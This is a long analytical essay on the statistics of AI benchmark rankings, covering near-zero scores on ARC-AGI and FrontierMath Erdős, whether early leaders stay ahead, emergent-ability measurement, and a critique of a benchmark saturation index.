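| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 25 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |

In the last row, A solved everything that B solved and five more questions. This is the best case for A, but the result still narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. To get below it, a system must solve at least six questions that its rival missed, even if the rival solved none that the system missed (2/2⁶ is about 0.03). So on one run of a benchmark that marks answers right or wrong, a leader with five or fewer correct answers can't pass this significance test against any rival, even one that scored zero.

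Pairing helps because it removes the luck that both systems share, such as an unusually hard set of questions. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the gap between two systems if their scores on individual questions have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. (His worked example puts the reduction at a third, but its figures come to a half.) Miller calls this reduction free, since the systems have already answered the questions. Pairing requires developers to publish results for each question, because nobody can work out the overlap from two totals.

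Statisticians can replace each system's rank with a confidence set, the range of ranks consistent with the data. They compare every pair of systems, using a stricter threshold because there are many comparisons. A system's best possible rank is one more than the number of rivals that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of systems minus the number that are clearly worse. The invented table has ten pairs, so each comparison gets a tenth of the 5% risk of a false positive, and a gap must exceed 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.96. If the systems' results are treated as independent, only the gap between A and E is large enough.

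| System | Score | Rank in the table | Ranks the data allow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6% | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| B | 5% | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| C | 4% | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| D | 3% | 4 | 1 to 5 |
| E | 2% | 5 | 2 to 5 |

Even D, with half of A's score, could be the best of the five. Dividing up the risk this way is cautious, and pairing would probably narrow the sets, but the table supports only the claim that A is better than E. Akhtar and colleagues base their index of benchmark saturation on a related comparison of the spread of the top five scores with the noise in them.

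### Why very hard questions reveal so little

Item response theory, the method from educational testing that helped to separate faulty questions from hard ones, also explains the floor effect. Write *P* for the chance of a correct answer, which falls as a question's difficulty rises above the system's skill, and γ, as before, for how sharply the question separates strong from weak. How much one answer narrows down the system's skill, its information, is

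γ²*P*(1 − *P*).

With γ = 1, a question that the system has a 50% chance of solving carries 0.25 units of information. A question it has a 2% chance of solving carries about 0.02, so it takes roughly 13 of those to provide as much information as one 50% question. At a 0.1% chance, it takes roughly 250. If lucky guesses are also possible, the information falls further, because a correct answer may not reflect ability.

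A given difference in skill is harder to detect near zero, even though a one-point gap in scores is easier to detect there. Scores near zero are less noisy, but the skill difference also changes them much less. Suppose that one system's skill is half a unit above another's. On questions that suit them, this raises the chance of success from 50% to 62%, and detecting that takes about 250 questions per system. On questions far too hard for them, it raises the chance from 1% to 1.6%, and detecting that takes about 5,000.

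Something like this happened when the ARC Prize Foundation replaced its first set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, with a harder one. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists scores on both sets. OpenAI's o3 led the smaller o3-mini by 53.0% to 34.5% on the old puzzles, but the two tied at 3.0% on the new ones. ARChitects, an entry from the foundation's 2024 competition, led the winner of a 2020 contest by 39 points on the old set (56.0% to 17.0%) and by 0.9 points on the new one (2.5% to 1.6%). These models are old now, but they illustrate how much a lead can shrink when the test gets harder.

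*ARC-AGI-2* adds that accuracies below 5% "are generally not treated as meaningful", because simple heuristics or accidental pattern matches can produce them. That warning is reasonable for those puzzles but doesn't work as a general rule, because the right threshold depends on the number of questions and on what a system could score without the ability being tested.

The theory assumes that one kind of skill accounts for all the answers, so it can't describe a system that fails easy questions but solves a few very hard ones, a pattern that does occur in mathematics.

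### Two solutions out of 68

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, most of them posed by Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. Every model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none.

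Astra's two solutions in 68 attempts give a rate of 2.9%, with a Wilson interval from 0.8% to 10.1%. Each rival's interval runs from 0% to 5.3%, so they overlap widely. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if Astra and one rival were equally good, given two solutions in total. The probability that both would fall among Astra's attempts is (68 × 67)/(136 × 135), or 0.25. Including the equally extreme result in the rival's favour doubles this to 0.50. Astra would have needed six solutions to the rival's none for a p-value below 0.05.

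Comparing Astra with all four rivals together lowers the probability to 0.04, but anyone doing this calculation has already seen which model came first. If all five models were equally good, the chance that both solutions would go to the same model, whichever it was, is about 0.20. Once you allow for this luckiest-system problem, the benchmark scores don't establish that Astra has a higher success rate.

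Astra's accepted proofs show that it can solve problems of this kind, because a model can't get a research-level Lean proof past the checker by guessing. The checker, called Comparator, rebuilds each submission in isolation and accepts it only if it proves the identical statement from permitted axioms. Unless the checker has a bug or the formal statement contains a mistake, one accepted proof shows that a model can produce one. Astra's 3% is therefore meaningful, although *ARC-AGI-2* would disregard a 3% score on its own benchmark.

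Epoch AI also made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied agent setups. Counting the benchmark run, Astra disproved problem 74, on colouring infinite graphs, in all six attempts, and proved problem 126, on the prime factors of sums, in all four. A model with a 3% chance on every problem would almost never do that. Astra is much more like the version of A that solves the same questions every time.

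All ten of those solutions cost less than $300. Astra solved three more problems at least once, but each of those solutions cost more than $300. Adamczewski and Bloom count 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems, with no solutions. Another run of the benchmark would therefore probably give a score near 3% again. The standard error of 2 points estimates how much the score might have differed if Bloom had chosen other problems.

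The repeated attempts also strengthen the case that Astra is better than its rivals on these two problems. Without the benchmark run, which drew attention to them, Astra has five successes in five attempts at problem 74 and three in three at problem 126, while the four rivals have one failure each on both. If every attempt at a given problem had the same chance of success, the probability that all the successes were Astra's would be 1/126 for the first problem and 1/35 for the second, or about 1 in 4,400 for both.

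That calculation needs some caution. The extra attempts didn't follow the benchmark's protocol, and the counts include only attempts that had reached a verdict. Failed attempts run until they run out of money or time, so the unfinished attempts may include a larger share of failures. Most importantly, the evidence covers two problems that drew attention because Astra had solved them. Giving the rivals several attempts at all 68 problems would be a fairer test.

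With so few solutions, one accounting decision can change the score by half. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices at the time, so Epoch AI's software used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's prices were in fact about twice as high, and attempts recorded as reaching the $300 limit had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the actual prices. This removed Astra's $405 disproof of problem 1 and reduced its total from three solutions to two. They admit that the correction is imperfect, because Astra had paced its work using a figure that overstated its remaining budget.

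The rivals' zeros are weaker evidence about mathematical ability than Astra's two proofs, because a model could find a correct argument and run out of budget while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another Erdős problem for which an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean because it relied on a deep result that the Lean library lacked.

The comparison will also get harder to repeat. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. Later models may learn those solutions in training, so Epoch AI's remedy is to compare models only on problems that were still open at their training cutoff. Removing all 17 would leave 51 problems, and a model that failed every one could still have a true success rate of 5.7%.

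### How ARC-AGI-3 got a different launch leader

The launch leader on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games that followed ARC-AGI-2, changed between two versions of the benchmark's paper. The March 2026 version of the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.26%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with 0.25% and Grok 4.20 with 0.00%. The April version put Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. GPT-6 Astra has since done far better, but these results show how small a change in score can reorder systems near zero.

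The scoring rule rewards models for using fewer actions. For every level a model completes, ARC Prize divides a human's number of actions by the model's and squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the paper's formula weights the levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the first level is worth a fifteenth of the game's score. The official score averages 55 games, so completing the first level of one five-level game in as many actions as the human adds 0.12 points.

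Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 was 0.11 points, less than the value of a single first level. But the paper also gives a minimum of six levels per game, and with six, a first level is worth 0.09 points, slightly less than the lead. First levels are deliberately easy tutorials that random play sometimes clears.

Games earn partial credit, so the right-or-wrong formula for the standard error doesn't apply here. Miller uses the observed spread of scores instead, because the formula overstates the error in such cases. Suppose Gemini earned its 0.37% only by clearing the first level of three different games at human speed. The standard error would then be about 0.21 points, compared with 0.8 under the right-or-wrong formula, but that is still nearly double the lead.

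On April 14, ARC Prize changed the human baseline for each level from the second-fewest actions any tester needed to the median. It also raised the maximum credit for a level from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route, so a tight baseline partly measured luck. Also, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%.

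Both fixes are sensible, but they don't help all models equally. Suppose the second-best human finished a level in 20 actions and the median human in 30. Model X clears one such level in 20 actions, and model Y clears six in 60 actions each. For simplicity, assume all levels have equal weight.

| | Credit under the old rule | Credit under the new rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X, one level in 20 actions | 100% of a level | 115% of a level |
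| Y, six levels in 60 actions each | 67% of a level | 150% of a level |

The new baseline multiplies each of Y's small credits by 2.25, while the cap limits X's gain to 15%, so Y overtakes X although neither has played another move. Opus 4.6's score doubled between the two versions of the paper. Gemini's can have risen by at most about a third, because a larger rise would have kept it ahead. This is consistent with Gemini having earned most of its points on levels it cleared at close to human speed.

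The rescoring is the most likely reason the leader changed, though other causes could have contributed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 public games on the same day. Part of the difference could come from similar edits to the non-public games used for the official scores, or from ARC Prize running the models again. ARC Prize describes the overall effect of the scoring changes as a marginal increase of half a point. That is marginal for a human who scores near 100%, but it is more than any model scored at launch.

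The next models tested also scored near zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7's predecessor had scored 0.50%, but a few tutorial levels would cover the difference, so it is no basis for calling Opus 4.7 a weaker model. ARC Prize's staff learned more by reviewing 160 replays together with the models' written reasoning. In one common failure, a model correctly recognized an action's immediate effect but formed a wrong idea of how the whole game worked. A replay can show how far a model got before it went wrong, even when it earned no points for the level.

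## Does leading near zero predict who will lead later?

First place can predict how the same systems would rank on new questions, or whose systems will lead a year or two later. The best evidence for trusting ranks comes from image recognition and concerns the first kind of prediction.

### The order held when the scores fell

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new tests for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two benchmarks in which a program must name what a picture shows. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years and might have tuned their models to the particular pictures in the original tests. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues gathered 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period as the originals and paid workers to label them under the original instructions. They made a CIFAR-10 test of 2,000 pictures in a similar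 way, then ran models from a decade of research on the old and new tests.

ImageNet accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, an early neural network, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

with both accuracies in percent.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new pictures were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. Bad luck can't explain the fall, because a test of 10,000 pictures is accurate to about one point. The slope of 1.11 means that later models gained slightly more on the new pictures than on the old ones. They should have gained less if researchers had tuned them to the old pictures.

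*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what benchmark results can justify, treats rankings as safer evidence than scores. A model's ImageNet score doesn't give its error rate on images in general, but models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image benchmarks. The study credits Salaudeen and Hardt (2026) with the argument that this tendency is enough to justify using ImageNet to track engineering progress.

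Text models can show the same pattern. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for library cataloguing, compared the order of 24 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare it. For an earlier, smaller set of models, the order on the benchmark had correlations of 0.88 and 0.78 with the order on two collections of real text, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. *SHELF* then set a pass mark of 0.6 before trying three more versions of the task, and all four versions passed.

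First place was less stable than the order as a whole. The original ImageNet leader came third on the new test, and the model that had been fourth came first. The two models had scored 82.9% and 82.5% on the old images, and both scored 72.2% on the new ones.

### Why the ImageNet result doesn't reach the floor

The ImageNet models scored between 21% and 83% on the original test, and the CIFAR-10 models between 83% and 98%. The ImageNet line can't extend to zero, because it predicts a negative score on the new test for any model that scored below about 18% on the original. It was already inaccurate at the lower end of the measured range. For an older method that scored 35.1% on the original test, it predicts 18.8% on the new one, but the method scored 24.1%.

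A curve could fix that without changing the order of the models. Noise is a bigger problem. Educational testers have a formula for how closely scores on two similar tests should agree. If the systems' true rates have variance *T*, and luck adds variance *E* to each score, the expected correlation is

*T* / (*T* + *E*).

Suppose the true rates of a group of image models have a standard deviation of 10 points. On 10,000 pictures, a model with about 70% accuracy has a standard error of 0.46 points, so the correlation is 100/100.21, or 0.998. On the invented benchmark, the five scores have a variance of 2.5. Luck contributes about 0.76 and real differences the other 1.74, so the correlation is about 0.69. If the true differences between the five systems were half as large, the correlation would be about 0.36.

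Even if the invented scores were the systems' true success rates, A would finish behind B on about a quarter of new tests. So the ImageNet result supports trusting ranks when the systems are far apart and the test is large, and neither is usually true when scores are near zero. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, o3 led o3-mini by more than 18 points, but the two tied on the harder set.

### Four benchmarks that began with low scores

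Predicting future leaders is even harder, because new systems replace the ones that were tested first. The table gives the best scores at launch and the latest best scores for four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | OpenAI's o3-mini, 13.4% (early 2025, text-only questions) | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 55.5% (August 2026) |
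| ARC-AGI-2 | preview of OpenAI's o3, about 4% (March 2025) | about 95% in OpenAI's own table (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 97.6% on a corrected set (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.37%, or Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 0.50% after rescoring (spring 2026) | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% (September 2026) |

Two developers that placed low when Humanity's Last Exam launched, xAI and Anthropic, later took first place. At the benchmark's launch, xAI's Grok 2 came seventh of eight models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came sixth. The directory There's An AI For That lists 44.4% for xAI's Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025, the highest score in its list up to that date. The companies reported the scores in that list themselves, and not always under the same conditions. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*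 ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first and its Claude Opus 5 second, with 54.9%.

Phan and colleagues had a reasonable idea of how fast scores would rise. They thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025, and the first score above 50% in the directory's list, Kimi's, came a few months after that. But the launch ranking did not indicate that xAI, which makes Grok, or Anthropic would later come first.

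On ARC-AGI-2, Google overtook OpenAI early in 2026, when Gemini's Deep Think scored 84.6%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Deep Think had scored below 50% on Humanity's Last Exam a week earlier, so a leader on one hard benchmark can still get most of another wrong. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4% in July and calls its results competitive with those of earlier leaders.

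We can't learn much from FrontierMath Tier 4 about whether an early lead lasts. A score of 5% on the original 50 problems meant two or three solutions, so the leader at launch was at most three problems ahead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the latest score, on the corrected set, to 98%.

On ARC-AGI-3, the answer depends on which version of the launch results you use. Under the March scoring, Google led at launch and Anthropic later overtook it. Under the April scoring, Anthropic led at launch and was still ahead in July, when Opus 5 reached 30.2%, before Astra passed it in September. Opus 4.7 had scored close to zero only a few months before Opus 5's result. Harness settings could also have affected the early order, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when two settings were enabled.

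In all three cases where the lead can be traced, another developer took it within about a year and a half. This is weak evidence that an early lead doesn't predict a later one. If each launch leader had an even chance of leading at a chosen later date, none of the three would be leading one time in eight. If four developers were equally likely to lead, this would happen 42% of the time. The cases also involve the same few companies, and the result for ARC-AGI-3 depends on whether July or September is chosen.

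Leads change hands on benchmarks with higher scores too. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' general index, with a score of 65. Showing that leads near zero are unusually short-lived would require comparing many benchmarks where scores started low with many where they started high.

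### The Olympiad test

Results from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad give some support to the idea that early ranks predict later ones. The contest gives strong high-school students six problems that require full proofs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave the problems to eleven models, four times each. Two judges with Olympiad experience marked every proof out of seven, with partial credit, so a perfect total was 42.

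Seven of the models averaged 2.0 points or less, which is under 5%. Only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks. The other four models, all relatively new at the time, averaged between 8.0 and 12.6 points, mostly from the two easiest problems. Each of these four can be matched with an older model from the same developer.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | R1, 2.0 points | R1 (May 2025), 12.6 points |
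| Google | Flash-Thinking, 1.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10.3 |
| OpenAI | o1-pro, 1.2 | o3, 9.1 |
| OpenAI, smaller models | o3-mini, 0.9 | o4-mini, 8.0 |

The order is the same in both columns. If the older models' order had no bearing on the newer models' order, the two would match one time in 24. But Petrov and colleagues found that their test couldn't establish the order within either group of models. The pairs were also chosen after the results were known, and Flash-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ in size. Of the four newer models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public, so the others' training data might have included solutions. All four newer models were also tested after the first round of marking, when the judges could no longer work fully blind.

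The low scores did not predict how soon models would improve. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's July 2025 announcement that an advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The announcement came only four months after the USA contest, although it concerned a different contest and a stronger system.

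### How steady progress can look like a jump

Low scores can rise so suddenly partly because of the marking rule. In the earlier example, a ten-step task earns credit only when it is finished. The table shows how the score changes as the success rate on each step rises by five percentage points with each new version of a system.

| Success per step | Whole tasks completed | Gain from the previous version |
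| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 2.8% | |
| 75% | 5.6% | 2.8 points |
| 80% | 10.7% | 5.1 points |
| 85% | 19.7% | 9.0 points |
| 90% | 34.9% | 15.2 points |
| 95% | 59.9% | 25.0 points |

The first and last improvements raise the success rate per step by the same amount, but the last adds nine times as much to the score. On a benchmark of 50 such tasks, the first version would complete one or two, and the sixth would complete about 30.

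ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring rule has a similar effect. If a model finishes every level, cutting its actions from four times the human count to three times adds about 5 points to its score, and cutting them from three times to two times adds about 14.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this mechanism to challenge claims about emergent abilities, which appear suddenly and unpredictably as models get larger. They assume that a model with *N* parameters predicts each token (a chunk of text) correctly with probability

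*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α),

where *c* is positive and α is negative, so *p* rises smoothly with size. If an answer is *L* tokens long and every token must be right, accuracy is about *p*^*L*, which can stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply. The expected number of wrong tokens is about *L*(1 − *p*), which falls smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on arithmetic. Scores for exact answers to longer sums seemed to jump as the models got larger, but when the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance, which earlier tests had too few questions to show.

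"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two marking rules. One gave credit only for an exact match and the other only for choosing the right option. The jumps identified in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under a continuous measure.

### Do some jumps survive better measurement?

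Several later papers argue that some do. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Performance began to improve only once the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had fallen below a certain level. The same turning point appeared in accuracy, the probability given to the right answer, and a continuous error score. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted performance mainly against model size rather than training loss, so the two results can both be right.

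The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that discontinuities remain on some tasks even after the measure changes, including modular arithmetic and some translation tasks. It also questions BIG-Bench's rule for detecting jumps, which divides the range of scores by a typical change between neighbouring models and counts a result above 100 as a jump. If four models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result would be 85/10, or 8.5. The rule would therefore miss the rise from 20% to 90%, which most people would call a jump.

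Luck in training may also matter. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random starting conditions. On an addition task, their results fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure. If large models behave the same way, which developer's model improves sharply first could depend partly on luck, and the early ranking would be a poor guide to which one does. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, though again in small models.

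The dispute is therefore about how many jumps remain after better measurement. Either way, a rise from 1% to 30% on an all-or-nothing benchmark is poor evidence of a sudden change in ability. But if some changes are abrupt, even a precise early ranking may not show who will make them first.

### Measures that work below the floor

Partial credit can separate systems that look alike on whole tasks. Suppose success on one step doesn't affect another, and two systems succeed on 72% and 70% of the steps in the ten-step tasks. They would then complete about 3.7% and 2.8% of the tasks. On 500 tasks, that gap is 0.8 standard errors. If testers mark all 5,000 steps separately, the gap in step success is 2.2 standard errors, which is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

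A system can earn most of the partial credit and finish almost no tasks. If one step is stopping it and its developer can't fix that step, a rival that earns less partial credit but finishes more tasks will stay ahead.

Partial credit can also change which real system ranks first. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* lists Codex first by tasks passed, with 24.0% to Ale Claw's 23.0%. Ale Claw leads on average partial credit, with 45.8% to Codex's 42.8%. Both ran GPT-5.5, so the difference comes from the harness or from chance.

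Someone also has to judge the partial work accurately. When Petrov and colleagues had models mark the Olympiad proofs using the marking scheme and a correct solution, the scores were up to 22 times as high as the human judges' scores. The human judges gave Alibaba's QwQ 1.2 points, placing it near the bottom, while o3-mini gave it 23.8, placing it first. The marks from o4-mini were closer to the human judges' but favoured OpenAI's models.

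Repeated attempts can detect abilities too unreliable to show up in a single run. If one system succeeds on 0.5% of attempts and another on 0.1%, both will score zero on a single run of 100 questions more than half the time. With 100 attempts at every question, the first should get about 50 successes and the second about 10, a difference that luck is unlikely to explain. The result would still apply only to those 100 questions, and the testers would need a cheap and reliable way to check 20,000 answers. More attempts also help less when a system keeps making the same mistake, as in the Olympiad test, where models often tried the same wrong approach all four times.

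A tester who can see a model's probabilities can look at the probability it assigns to the right answer. Suppose one model gives the right option 5% and another gives it 30%, but each gives a wrong option a higher probability. Both get the question wrong, though the second is much closer to getting it right. Over many questions, these probabilities can reveal an improvement before accuracy changes.

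The Brier score, the continuous measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used for LaMDA, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model that puts all its confidence in one option and is right 60% of the time scores a worse 0.80, even though it answers far more questions correctly. Testers should report the Brier score beside accuracy because overconfidence raises it as well as ignorance. The score is hard to use with models that reason at length before they answer, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning, so testers have to sample many attempts anyway.

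## What does first place mean once scores reach the top?

The best scores on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4 were about 5% or less at launch and are now about 95% or more. First place also means little when scores are near 100%. In the scores that Akhtar and colleagues collected for their study of saturation, o3 came first on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with 99.2%, and Claude Opus 4 came fifth with 98.2%. They were five questions apart, which is too few to rule out luck on a single run.

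### How the saturation index works

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models are tied and score near the ceiling, and stagnant when they are tied but not near the ceiling. Stagnation can come from limits that today's models share, from noise or from faults in the benchmark, and a new kind of model may end it. Neither definition depends on human performance, because models that have all overtaken people may still differ from one another.

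To measure saturation, they compare the leader's score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best score, *s*₅. For a test of *n* questions, they estimate the standard error of the gap as

SE = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*^α).

They then divide the gap by this error and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, and *S* = exp(−*R*²).

An *S* near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the noise. The paper labels values of 0.9 or more "very high" saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 "high", 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 "low", and anything smaller "very low".

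With α = 1, the formula gives the ordinary standard error for two independent scores. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5, which treats a test of 2,500 questions as if it had only 50. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the biggest ones to dominate.

This choice matters a great deal. Suppose that on a test of 2,500 questions the leader scores 5% and the fifth system scores 3%.

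| α | Questions counted | Gap in standard errors | *S* | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 (default) | 50 | 0.51 | 0.77 | high |
| 1 | 2,500 | 3.6 | 0.000002 | very low |

The leader answered 125 questions correctly and the fifth system answered 75, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. The benchmark still counts as highly saturated by default, despite this gap and even though nobody can answer 95% of the questions.

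The index also leaves out the second condition. Akhtar and colleagues use the leader's own score as their estimate of the ceiling, so every leader has reached it by definition. *S* would still be 0.77 if the two scores were 97% and 95% instead of 5% and 3%, because *s*(1 − *s*) is the same at both ends of the scale. *S* therefore can't be used to tell saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster of low scores doesn't mean the task is solved, and they describe LiveBench, where the top models score about 79%, as stagnating. Yet its *S* of 0.99 places it among their most saturated benchmarks.

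Setting α to 1 would create the opposite problem. The top and bottom scores of five equally good systems will be about 1.6 ordinary standard errors apart on average. With α = 1, that gap gives an *S* of about 0.07, so they would get the label "low saturation". On a test of 2,500 questions, the default gives 0.95, which correctly indicates a tie, but it also reports ties between systems that really differ.

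The table recalculates *S* for the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues discuss in detail.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | *S* with α = 0.5 | Gap in ordinary standard errors | *S* with α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 | 0.0002 |
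| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 | almost 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 | almost 0 |

Akhtar and colleagues are right that Humanity's Last Exam retains strong discriminative power, because the gap between its top scores is 8.7 standard errors when calculated with the ordinary standard error. By their default calculation, however, the gap is only 1.23 standard errors, below the 1.96 they require for a real difference. MATH-500 and LiveBench have no clear gap by either calculation.

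Their sensitivity analysis shows the same weakness across all 60 benchmarks. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 barely alters the order of the benchmarks (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% keep the same label. Raising α can only lower *S*, so the other 49 must have moved to a less saturated category, mostly the next one down. Using the top three models instead of the top five changes about half of the labels.

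Some discount on test size is defensible, because public leaderboards mix results from different harnesses, and adding questions doesn't remove that kind of noise. But nobody has shown that the square root is the right discount. The index is a reasonable way to compare how tightly the top scores cluster on different benchmarks, but a poor way to decide whether any one benchmark is saturated.

### What 60 benchmarks showed

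By the default index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. With any α between 0.5 and 1, the total would be 29 or lower. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation and safety research, stresses that the result is about top scores being close together, which can happen well below the ceiling. It doesn't mean that models have mastered nearly half of the benchmarks.

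Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend wasn't statistically significant by itself, but age had one of the most consistent effects in a regression that included other features. Akhtar and colleagues think developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed test, though their data can't show the cause. Once they controlled for age, how often researchers cited a benchmark was no longer detectably related to its saturation.

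Larger tests had lower saturation, but the formula itself produces some of this effect. If the leader scores 5% and the fifth system 3%, the saturation index *S* is 0.89 on 500 questions, 0.77 on 2,500 and 0.31 on 50,000. The index should fall, because more questions help to tell systems apart, but the link between size and saturation isn't independent evidence that larger benchmarks last longer.

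Akhtar and colleagues also reject the idea that keeping test questions private slows saturation. They found no benefit from privacy, but with 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, they could hardly have found one. Even if all 29 highly saturated benchmarks had been public, Fisher's exact test would have given a p-value of 0.11, which misses the usual threshold for significance.

Models seemed to take longer to reach top scores on expert-written benchmarks than on others of similar age, and ARC-AGI was one example. That observation reflected scores at the time, and models have now come close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-2 as well.

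### What a full score can show

Suppose five systems each answer all 500 questions on a test correctly. The test cannot rank them, but the bound for a system with no successes can be applied to failures instead. At 95% confidence, each system would answer at least 99.4% of such questions correctly. If all five had answered none correctly, they would also be tied, and the bound would show only that each has a success rate below 0.6%.

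A valid test can show mastery when scores are at its ceiling, but not when they are at its floor. The nearly identical high marks of Glaser's pupils meant that the teaching had worked. A system near the floor may still have shown that it can solve particular problems, as GPT-6 Astra did with its two Erdős conjectures, but it hasn't mastered the kind of problem the benchmark contains.

A test is valid only if its questions represent the task, its grader accepts correct answers, and the systems work the answers out rather than remember them. Akhtar and colleagues add that top scores can also converge because a test has lost resolution, meaning it is too small or too shallow to reveal the differences that remain. Testers can check for this by adding new questions that cover more of the same task. Mastery is the better explanation if the scores stay high, but if they spread out, the old test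 was failing to reveal differences between the systems.

### The plateau on SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark's real ceiling can be well below 100%. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug description and the code from before the repair, then writes a fix. The fix must pass tests that are hidden from the model. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

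Scores rose quickly at first and then slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the models or the benchmark had caused the slowdown, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

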